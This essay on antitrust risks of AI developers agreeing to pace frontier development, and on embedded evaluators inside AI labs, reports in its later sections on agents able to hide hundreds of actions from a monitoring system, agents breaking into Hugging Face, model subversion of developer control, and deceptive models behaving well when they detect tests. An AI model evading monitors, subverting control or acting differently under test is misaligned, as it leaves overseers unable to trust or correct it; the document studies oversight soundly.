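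An agreement under Section 1 requires only that the companies reached an understanding, even if it is unwritten and unenforceable. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that companies do not break Section 1 merely by behaving alike, even if each is watching the others. But companies can reach an understanding without meeting. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of two cinema chains sent the same letter to eight film distributors, naming all eight as recipients and asking them to impose restrictions on competing cinemas. The Court held it was enough that each distributor knew the plan called for joint action and went along with it. Keeping a pacing agreement voluntary therefore does not protect developers, because a court can punish them for an agreement it would not enforce.

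Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", which the Supreme Court set out in three steps in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018). The plaintiff must show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The defendants can then show that it also has some benefit for competition, such as a better product. If they succeed, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive arrangement would have brought the same benefit. A few kinds of agreement, such as those to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, are illegal "per se", meaning that courts condemn them without hearing any justification.

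A joint limit on output is the hardest case for developers because a pacing agreement closely resembles one. Suppose three developers agree that none of them will train a model using more than 10^27 operations before next January. For some months their customers get weaker models than they otherwise would, at the same price, and no developer has to worry about losing those customers to the other two. The law firm Holland & Knight thinks safety arguments are unlikely to save an agreement that a court classes as a "naked" restraint, one whose only purpose is to restrict production.

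Developers could reply that a company that delays its next model can still sell as much of its current one as customers want, so a limit on pace isn't quite a limit on output. Felstead (2025) also points out in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that courts sometimes decline to apply the per se rule to arrangements they have little experience with. Per se treatment is therefore a serious risk but not a certainty. If private plaintiffs sue and win, the developers owe them three times their damages. State attorneys general can also sue, and the Department of Justice can bring criminal charges.

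### Why an effective pause resembles a cartel

Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, argues that the features that make a pause work also help prove an illegal agreement. A firm commitment shows that the parties reached an understanding. A duty to report failed tests gives each developer information about its rivals' unreleased products. Verification shows that each developer was relying on the others' restraint, and penalties show that they expected one another to be tempted to break the agreement. The developers' lawyers could make the agreement easier to defend in court by removing any of these features, but developers could then break it more easily.

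A pacing agreement resembles a cartel quite closely. Economists explain how cartels survive with much the same reasoning that Telser applied to self-enforcing agreements. Competition authorities deliberately make betraying a cartel more attractive, for instance by sparing the first member that confesses. A pacing agreement has a better purpose, but it also needs quick detection of violations and credible punishment, which a judge will have seen in price-fixing cases.

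The developers' legal risk depends on how much they promise one another. Felstead examines the four versions of coordinated pausing and finds little risk in voluntary pausing, as long as each developer decides alone. A company can easily go beyond that. In its charter, for example, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious rival's project if the rival comes close to building AGI (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work). OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but it could presumably assist the rival only with the rival's consent, and the two would then have an agreement under which one competitor stops competing.

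The pausing agreement carries the greatest risk because direct competitors contract with each other to limit research, development and supply. The mutual auditor version is easier to defend because each developer signs only with the auditor, and an independent auditor applying fixed tests leaves the companies less room to manipulate the result. But Felstead warns that one company's failed test would still stop another company's work, much as a joint limit on output would.

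Antitrust lawyers call separate contracts with a common partner a hub and spokes. Here the auditor is the hub and the contracts are the spokes. Mondaq's *agentic ai future issues* explains that such an arrangement has traditionally not broken the law if it lacks a rim, which is an agreement among the competitors themselves. Whether a rim exists would depend largely on the contracts' terms. A developer might sensibly promise the auditor to stop when its own model fails, even if no other developer signed. But promising to stop when a rival's model fails makes little sense unless the rivals accept the same term, so a court could infer that the developers had agreed with one another, as it did with the film distributors.

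The last version, a legal duty to pause, avoids the problem because companies that obey a statute are not conspiring. Informal government approval would not have the same effect. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known of and approved their scheme to prop up petrol prices, but the Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity. If the signatories of the White House Accord added a limit on training runs, the President's approval would probably not protect them either.

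### Whether a court would accept safety as a reason

Developers would defend a pause by saying it prevents a catastrophe. Two Supreme Court cases suggest how likely that defence is to succeed.

In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court reviewed limits that the National Collegiate Athletic Association, which governs American college sport, had set on how many football games its member universities could show on television. The Court said it would ordinarily condemn such limits per se, but it applied the rule of reason because college football needs some agreement among competitors. Teams must agree on the rules and the number of players before they can play. The NCAA still lost because teams could play football without the television limits. Developers could argue that safe frontier models also require some cooperation among rivals. But companies can build frontier models without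 a joint pause, so developers would have to persuade the court that a safe model is a different product, which companies racing each other cannot build.

*National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) is a worse precedent for the developers. The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to compete on price. The society argued that competitive bidding would lead to cheap, careless work and endanger the public. The Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition is good for the public, so companies could not defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself was dangerous. Even under the rule of reason, then, the developers would need to show that their agreement benefits competition, and a lower risk of catastrophe might not count as such a benefit.

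Felstead sees some merit in the reply that frontier AI is different in kind, because its risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who aren't party to any transaction. This is a good argument for changing the law, but a weaker one for distinguishing the 1978 case. A collapsing bridge can also kill people who never hired the engineer, so the difference is mainly one of scale, and the Court's reasoning did not depend on how many people bad engineering might kill.

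### Ways around the problem

The most promising legal reply is that the pause is an ancillary restraint, one that helps a larger, useful cooperation work. In *Polk Bros. v. Forest City Enterprises* (1985), two retailers had built shared premises and agreed which goods each would sell there. Dividing up products is ordinarily a per se offence, but the federal appeals court applied the rule of reason because the retailers might not have joined the project without the promise.

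By the same logic, two developers could set up a joint testing laboratory and agree that neither will release a model while the laboratory is testing it. The delay supports the testing and lasts only until the testing is finished. A promise to hold back all large training runs until safety research catches up would be much harder to defend this way, because the laboratory could operate without it.

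Alternatively, the developers could agree on a safety standard and leave the timing to each company. If they agree on which tests a model should pass before release, and those tests take four months, models will appear later, but only as a by-product. Holland & Knight thinks a court would view a promise to slow down collectively very differently from a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable.

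The wording would not help much if internal messages showed that the companies had chosen the tests because they would cause delay. Companies have misused safety standards before. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members, who voted to keep plastic conduit out of the association's code. Leading developers might likewise write tests that only they can afford.

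The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives developers partial protection. Courts must judge qualifying joint ventures by the rule of reason, and ventures that notify the authorities owe actual rather than triple damages if they lose. Felstead thinks that joint testing methods and shared measures of model robustness would probably qualify. But the Act excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or supply of a participant's products. It also excludes most restrictions on a participant's research outside the venture, and a limit on training would be such a restriction. The Act protects standards organisations too, but not the companies that take part in them.

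Felstead's *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026) proposes that Congress amend the Act to allow pauses that respond to a specific danger, provided the process is transparent, time-limited and open to review. Another model is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies exchange information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for exchanging "information or assistance" about the risks of frontier models. That would make it legally safer to warn a rival about a dangerous capability, but a promise to stop training less clearly counts as information or assistance.

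### The case against the developers

Four subscribers to AI services raised these issues in court six days after Amodei published his essay on pacing. They filed *Buist v. Anthropic* on 18 September in the federal court for the Northern District of California (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*). They want to represent everyone who pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Google's AI services. The defendants are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The plaintiffs make a single claim under Section 1 and seek triple damages and an order ending the alleged agreement.

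The plaintiffs rely heavily on the companies' public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). In their account, Amodei proposed industry-wide coordination on the morning of 12 September, and Musk replied within about an hour that "Dario is right". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then agreed that frontier development needed to be paced and committed OpenAI to the first step of Amodei's plan. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also endorsed Amodei's essay. The plaintiffs further allege that the companies coordinated privately through a working group that had met regularly since July.

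*Interstate Circuit* helps the plaintiffs because a public invitation followed by public acceptances can amount to an agreement. But a person can agree with an essay without promising its author to do anything. Altman's only specific commitment was to admit outside evaluators, which does not limit any company's output. Each company also had its own reasons to slow down after the Hugging Face break-in. The private working group may therefore matter more than the posts, depending on what it discussed.

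The claim for damages is unusual because no price has gone up. The plaintiffs argue that they pay the same subscription for a service that will improve more slowly than it would have under competition. They concede that products have not yet shown any effect. To take invented figures, if 30 million people paid $20 a month and slower improvement made the service worth 5 per cent less, the loss would be $360 million a year, and tripled damages would be $1.08 billion. Companies of this size would probably have more to fear from an order to end the agreement than from damages on that scale.

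The plaintiffs object to rivals who, in the complaint's words, "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous" (quoted in CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption (The Korea Times, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Their argument closely follows *Professional Engineers*.

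So far the parties have fought over procedure. SpaceXAI tried to split off the claims against it and take them to arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in late October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). By 16 November the judge had refused to split off the claims (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). The court set the first case conference for 23 December.

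### Requests for an exemption

Amodei had anticipated the legal difficulty and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for a waiver. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October, AI companies had approached both Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had also tried to add such an exemption for AI to the annual defence bill.

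Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together, since both could protect them from new competitors. He was giving his personal opinion, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, also attacked the idea of a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules under an antitrust waiver. Republican Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would grant one.

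Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, was more welcoming. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that he thought existing law could accommodate coordination on safety, and that he offered to meet with any frontier developer that had a concern. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the division under President Biden, said that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't forbid it. These statements are reassuring for developers who want to share vulnerabilities and incident reports, but they don't settle whether rivals may agree on how fast to develop their models. Kanter also said that AI companies "do not need to coordinate" to deliver safe products.

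New guidance looks more likely than an exemption. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, over Ferguson's dissent. The agencies have since opened a public inquiry into whether to replace them, and Felstead notes that several submissions asked them to protect safety work between AI developers. The old guidelines presumed a collaboration lawful if its members had at most 20 per cent of the market, or if at least three independent research efforts competed with theirs. An agreement among most of the frontier developers would probably meet neither test, so new guidance would have to address safety directly. Developers can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states how the department expects to treat a particular plan. Neither guidance nor a letter would stop private plaintiffs like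 those in *Buist* from suing.

Antitrust specialists seem to prefer guidance too. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of them whether agreements to slow the release of new capabilities need special protection. Most opposed an exemption but thought guidance would help. One said that industries had long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred regulation in advance, arguing that developers had shown they could not be trusted to protect the public.

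Contributors disagreed most sharply over whether existing law is adequate. Several were content to leave genuine safety cooperation to the rule of reason. Another objected that this would invite judges to weigh lost competition against safety, which *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids and which antitrust agencies are not equipped to do. The objection is persuasive for a pacing agreement, because the main benefit developers would claim is safety.

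### The European Union and the car makers

European Union law is, if anything, more explicit. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition, and its examples include limits on "technical development", which a pacing agreement imposes by design. The article allows an exception if an agreement promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. Developers could at least argue that a pacing agreement meets these conditions, though the last would be difficult to meet if every leading company joined.

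In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding over diesel exhausts. Together with Daimler, which escaped a fine by revealing the cartel, they had agreed on the size of the tanks for AdBlue, a fluid that removes harmful nitrogen oxides. They had also assured one another that none would clean its exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. The Commission told them, however, that they could standardise the tank's filler neck and discuss quality standards for the fluid.

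The same distinction applies to developers who write common safety standards. The signatories of the White House Accord can much more safely agree on a minimum level of internal controls than on a maximum. If they also agreed not to exceed the minimum, to avoid spending more, they would be doing what the car makers did. Companies can also be investigated for agreeing to do more to protect health. In 2019 the US Justice Department investigated Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen after they accepted stricter emissions limits in a deal with California, though it closed the case within months without taking action.

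### The legally safest designs

The safest arrangement under American law is for each developer to hire an evaluator separately, set its own limits and let the evaluator publish whether the developer keeps them. Holland & Knight observes that embedded evaluators require no coordination between competitors. A rival can read the published findings and decide by itself how to respond.

A developer's limits should refer only to its own models. In June, Anthropic offered to slow down if others verifiably did the same. That offer was unilateral, but if rivals published matching offers, a plaintiff could describe the exchange as an invitation and its acceptance. A promise not to release a model until it passes a stated test carries much less risk.

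Using common testing methods and exchanging information about specific threats are also fairly safe under competition law, particularly if an open standards body runs the process. An evaluator that works for several developers should tell the others only whether a company kept its stated limit, because details such as release dates, prices and training plans help companies collude. But this caution slows detection, since delayed reports with little detail are less useful for catching a cheat, and a developer may gain from breaking a pacing agreement if detection takes more than a few months.

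Sharing an auditor becomes risky under competition law once the auditor's contracts require one developer to stop because another's model has failed. A direct contract between rivals that sets a joint limit and penalties is the riskiest arrangement. Developers that want either arrangement would do well to seek a business review letter first, and preferably a statute.

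## Independent evaluators inside the companies

Competition law encourages an arrangement in which each developer hires its own evaluator and its rivals read only the published findings. Each company then has to trust evaluators it did not choose. How much it can trust them depends on what they can see, what they may publish, and who pays them.

Amodei wants companies to admit embedded evaluators, who work in the developer's offices with continuing, employee-like access and can watch how a model develops during training.

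Most outside testing so far has been much briefer. The tester receives a model shortly before release, tests its abilities, and leaves. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous biological abilities, got four business days with OpenAI's Astra model. According to a standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

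A financial-style auditor returns at regular intervals, compares a company's records with a written standard, and gives an opinion on whether they comply. The reliability of that opinion depends on the quality of the standard and the records. A government inspector can have powers that private visitors lack, such as the power to enter a building, demand documents and penalise a refusal. An embedded evaluator works inside the company with its permission and has unusually good access, but the company can refuse its requests.

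### What each can detect

Nobody has measured how often any of these outsiders catches a breach, so the entries in this table are rough judgements. They assume the company would prefer to hide the breach.

| Breach | One-off tester | Financial-style auditor | Embedded evaluator | Government inspector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared training run | Very unlikely | Possible, if chip and cloud bills are in scope | Likely on systems it can see, unlikely elsewhere | Possible, with power to demand bills and contracts |
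| Skipped test | Only if the tester was to run it | Likely, from missing records | Very likely, and before release | Likely, but perhaps after release |
| Weakened safeguard | Only if the model's behaviour shows it | Possible, if the standard covers it | Likely, from code and settings | Possible, with enough technical staff |
| Concealed incident | Very unlikely | Unlikely without a written record | Possible, from logs and conversations | Possible, usually after a tip |

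An undeclared training run is the hardest breach for an embedded evaluator to find. The evaluator would need to see the schedule for all the company's chips, its contracts with cloud providers and its spending. A real assessment may cover far less. For example, METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, is to examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. METR may learn a great deal about that run without finding out whether OpenAI has an undeclared one.

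Weakened safeguards are a better target for evaluators inside a company. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each placed one researcher inside OpenAI to examine the system that monitors its AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. An outsider who could only send the model questions would have had little chance of finding that. However, OpenAI wanted to know about these flaws, whereas a company that had weakened a safeguard on purpose would try to steer evaluators away from it. OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes.

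Concealed incidents leave traces in logs and in what employees tell each other, but evaluators may have to read an enormous amount to find them. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), three outside researchers spent a total of six days on site after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) They had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, even though they knew which incident they were looking for. One of the researchers described the agents' analysis as often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, alleges that the incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

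### From a developer's claim to a published verdict

Even an evaluator with full access has to decide what to look for. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers' intentions, starts from specific claims that the developer wants others to believe. It proposes that outsiders assess not only the finished model but the whole training run, including intermediate versions of the model, the tasks and rewards used in training, and how the developer reacted to warning signs.

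OpenAI has agreed to a pilot in which six Apollo researchers will work inside the company for four months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms, and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds details about access. The assessment goes roughly as follows:

1. **The claims.** Apollo will assess four claims about subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its developer's control. These are that training gave models no incentive for it, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable.
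2. **The scope.** Apollo's access covers the agreed claims, particular models and set periods. OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to withhold it just because it is unfavourable.
3. **The examination.** Apollo looks at code, training data, the model's recorded reasoning and the rewards it received. It can also question intermediate versions of a model and run tests of its own.
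4. **The interviews.** Apollo can suggest people to talk to, but OpenAI decides which employees are available. Apollo may publish what it learns from them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.
5. **The redactions.** OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for a conclusion. It may not ask for a cut merely because a finding is unfavourable.
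6. **The verdict.** Apollo publishes one report on training incentives and another on tests, internal use and detectability. Each sets out its methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions it couldn't assess.

This procedure would suit a developer agreement because it turns a vague assurance into statements that evidence can contradict. For example, Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model in capabilities research could become the claim that nobody used the model for such research during those 14 days. An evaluator with access to the model's usage records could check that claim, but would still have to judge which research counted as safety work.

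Most of Apollo's claims are that something did not happen. An evaluator can refute such a claim with one example but can never quite prove it. Suppose an evaluator reads n randomly chosen records of a model's internal use and finds no attempt at subversion. If r is the true rate of attempts per record, the chance of finding none is (1 − r)^n. Setting this to 0.05 gives r ≈ 3/n, so the evaluator can be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is below about 3/n. After 10,000 clean records, the rate could still be 3 in 10,000, or 3,000 attempts in ten million records. If the evaluator recognises only half of the attempts it reads, that figure doubles to 6,000.

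Apollo can do better than reading at random by starting with behaviour that OpenAI's monitoring systems have already flagged. But the search then depends partly on those systems, and the fourth claim is about whether they work.

### Conditions for a credible evaluator

On 18 September, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed a letter on what evaluators need. The letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), comes from an industry group of evaluation organisations and lists five conditions:

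- **Independence.** Frontier developers should not own or govern the evaluator or have significant other business with it, and its payment must not depend on what it finds.
- **Plurality.** Each developer should admit several evaluation organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree.
- **Transparency.** Evaluators should disclose their methods, findings, access and terms. They should be able to speak to the board without a filter, and to publish evidence after a time-limited process that removes only sensitive material.
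- **Protection from retaliation.** A developer should not be able to sue evaluators or cut off their funding because it dislikes a reasonable method or conclusion.
- **Access.** Evaluators should see what senior employees doing the same kind of risk assessment can see, and be able to talk to relevant staff alone.

On the same day, Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic promised access "comparable to an employee's" so that evaluators can "verify that it is keeping its safety commitments", as quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. But it acknowledged that the field had not settled standards for access, reporting and funding, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

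On 15 October Anthropic announced firmer terms for METR, described in CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors: Apollo, METR, Transluce (a non-profit that studies AI behaviour) and Goodfire (a company that analyses the inner workings of models). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually frank about the pilot's terms.

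| Arrangement | Access | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Accenture at Anthropic | "Comparable to an employee's", with details still open | Reporting standards still open |
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with an office, company hardware and tools broadly like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | No prior approval; limited redactions for customer data, privileged information and some model details |
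| Apollo at OpenAI | Agreed claims, models and periods; staff whom OpenAI authorises | Its own conclusions; OpenAI may ask for redactions, and Apollo may explain their effect |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts | Its own report, on released models only; OpenAI may ask for redactions |

METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes closest to the conditions on access and transparency. Transluce writes that its access to OpenAI is "not comparable" to an employee's, although Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, points out that none of OpenAI's assessors can read its internal Slack messages. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI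 announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

OpenAI does well on plurality, with four organisations looking at different problems, but they are not equally independent. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

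Developers have a real reason to be cautious, because an evaluator who sees everything could take valuable secrets to a rival. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this risk explains why neither company has granted everything it promised. But a company breaking an agreement could give the same reason for keeping evaluators out.

OpenAI's four assessments concern the alignment of its models and the quality of its safeguards, so a rival couldn't use them to check whether OpenAI was keeping to an agreed pace. An earlier METR project at Anthropic came closer to such a check. Over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, Anthropic gave METR internal data and METR interviewed staff. On 5 November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. METR's staff disagreed among themselves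 about parts of the analysis, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. An outsider can evidently estimate a developer's pace, but perhaps not precisely enough to settle a dispute over whether it had exceeded a limit by 10 per cent.

### A breach the evaluator may not publish

Suppose Transluce finds during its six weeks that OpenAI has used an unreleased model in a way that breaks an agreement with its rivals. Transluce's contract bars it from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It would report the finding to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives its unredacted findings. The committee might stop the breach. But the other parties would learn nothing from Transluce and would keep following an agreement that OpenAI had broken. The publishing restriction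 also covers the models that matter most to a pacing agreement, because a developer can use an unreleased model to help build its successor.

The summer pilot at OpenAI had stricter terms. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary and could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed from it. Transluce and Apollo have better terms, because they can say when restrictions affected their conclusions. Transluce will also report which requests for access OpenAI declined.

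How much a reader can learn from such a notice depends on how often innocent companies redact. Take an invented case in which one company in ten is in breach, and a company in breach has a 90 per cent chance of redacting the relevant passage. If 40 per cent of innocent companies also redact it, to protect trade secrets, the probability that a company that redacts is in breach is

0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.4) = 0.2.

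If tighter rules reduced innocent redactions to 5 per cent, the probability would be about 0.67. Redaction would then make a company look guilty, so an innocent company would have good reason not to redact the evidence. The narrower grounds for redaction in METR's arrangement with Anthropic are therefore valuable even to readers who never see the redacted material.

But even a sympathetic developer may redact heavily. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said of METR's November report that "we redacted a lot", which made it harder for others to check METR's work. In his statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster. This is a fair point, but it means a pacing agreement can't rely on full publication.

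A developer agreement could instead guarantee the evaluator a narrow right to tell the other parties one of three things: that a company kept a stated limit, that it broke the limit, or that the evaluator could not tell. None of these answers has to reveal a trade secret, and such limited reports are also the safest under competition law. Without the third answer, a developer could withhold the decisive records and leave the evaluator with nothing to report.

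Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before findings are published. That delay makes sense for a security hole that criminals could exploit, but less so for an undeclared training run, because the developer would be gaining on its rivals in the meantime.

Evaluators sometimes publish unwelcome conclusions. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its own conclusion. Among other things, METR criticised how Anthropic had interpreted a survey on the use of its models. Anthropic gave METR employee-level access five months later, so at least one developer did not exclude an evaluator that had criticised it.

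### An evaluator who needs the company's money

Accenture has much to lose by displeasing Anthropic. In December 2025 Accenture announced a joint business group with Anthropic and plans to train about 30,000 of its professionals to use Claude. Anthropic also pays Accenture directly for the evaluation, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years. These ties do not meet the Forum's condition on independence, which rules out significant other business. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic says it is paying directly because the work is urgent and that long-term funding "should come from pooled or government sources".

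The partnership is too new to judge by its results, but financial auditing has a record going back decades. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites Arthur Andersen, which overlooked signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts and earning millions from it in consulting fees. One scandal can't show how common such failures are, and the research is more mixed than this case suggests.

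*Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) describes an experiment in which 139 professional auditors each judged five ambiguous accounting cases. Half imagined that the company under review had hired them, and the other half imagined that they had been hired by an outside firm dealing with that company. The first group was on average 30 per cent more likely to find that the accounts complied with the rules. No money changed hands, so real fees might produce a larger bias, although the risk of lawsuits and damaged reputations might reduce it.

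Studies of actual fees disagree. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson examined 3,074 company filings from 2001 and found more signs of manipulated earnings where auditors earned a larger share of their fees from non-audit services. But DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam studied more than 1,100 financially distressed companies and found that auditors with large consulting fees were no less willing to warn that a client might fail. They suggest that fear of litigation and lost reputation kept the auditors honest. Embedded evaluators probably feel less of that fear, since courts have almost no practice in judging bad evaluations of AI models, compared with decades of practice for financial audits.

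The most useful evidence for AI evaluation comes from pollution audits. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, ran a two-year field experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally each plant chose and paid its own environmental auditor. For a randomly selected group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other engineers repeat some of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, the researchers also paid these auditors for accuracy. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants then polluted less.

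The experiment tested all the changes together, so it can't show whether the central pool would have worked without the repeat measurements. The experiment's design would also be harder to copy with AI. An engineer can check a reading of a chimney's smoke by measuring it again, but two competent teams may test the same model and disagree.

Koivula and Tlaie propose something similar for AI. Developers would pay into a common fund run by an independent non-profit, and the fund would select and pay the assessors. A contribution of 0.05 per cent of capital spending on general-purpose AI would come to about $10 million to $50 million for each of the largest companies. That may be too little for embedded teams, since Anthropic alone expects to spend an average of at least $200 million a year on its effort with Accenture.

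They would also rotate assessors after a set period so that none grows too close to one company. However, *Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (Carcello and Nagy, 2004) found that fraud was more likely in the first three years of an auditor's relationship with a client, and no more likely in long relationships. A new auditor doesn't know where to look, and the same is probably true of a new evaluator facing an unfamiliar code base, so it may be better to rotate individuals at different times than to replace a whole team at once.

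A pooled fund would not remove every kind of dependence. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of computing power give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. It also shares a building with some AI company staff, and some people involved in its evaluations have close personal relationships with such staff. According to NPR, there are only a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world, and people with the right skills have often worked with the companies they assess. Apollo Research says it bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it, and the protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

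Evaluators' reliance on developers for access may be their most damaging dependence. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. Having a neutral body assign evaluators would change this only if developers had to admit whomever the body sent.

### What the science can't yet establish

Even a perfectly independent evaluator can't reliably tell whether a model is safe. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, considers the science "too nascent" for independent evaluations to certify that a system is safe, though it values them as a check on companies' claims.

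A model may fail to do something dangerous in a test for reasons other than being harmless. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists assumptions that evaluators have to make, including that they have thought of the important threats, chosen test tasks that resemble the real danger, and tried hard enough to draw out what the model can do. Barnett and Thiergart argue that many of these assumptions cannot currently be well justified. They would require developers to state and defend their assumptions, and to halt development if the defence is inadequate.

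Models that recognise tests make the problem worse, because a deceptive model could behave well whenever it detects signs of a test. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outsiders therefore need "white-box" access, which lets them examine and alter a model's internal workings as well as read its answers. Redwood Research considers two ways of showing that tests would catch a misaligned model. Testers can check whether the model could fool them, or they can plant bad behaviour in similar models and see whether the tests find it. Redwood argues that neither method yet gives strong support for that conclusion.

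Evaluators can also raise false alarms. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes how, in July 2025, AISI criticised many tests for scheming because they relied on anecdotes, lacked control conditions or led researchers to exaggerate. Researchers who run such tests reply that an extreme scenario can show what a model can do, even if it doesn't show what the model will usually do. That is a reasonable defence of the research, but a company facing a penalty would object to a finding based on a scenario that someone had adjusted until the model misbehaved.

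Evaluation is also expensive. In *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, Chen, Rabanser and colleagues report that evaluating several agents on one benchmark cost tens of thousands of dollars in credits. They also warn that results in one setting may not carry over to another.

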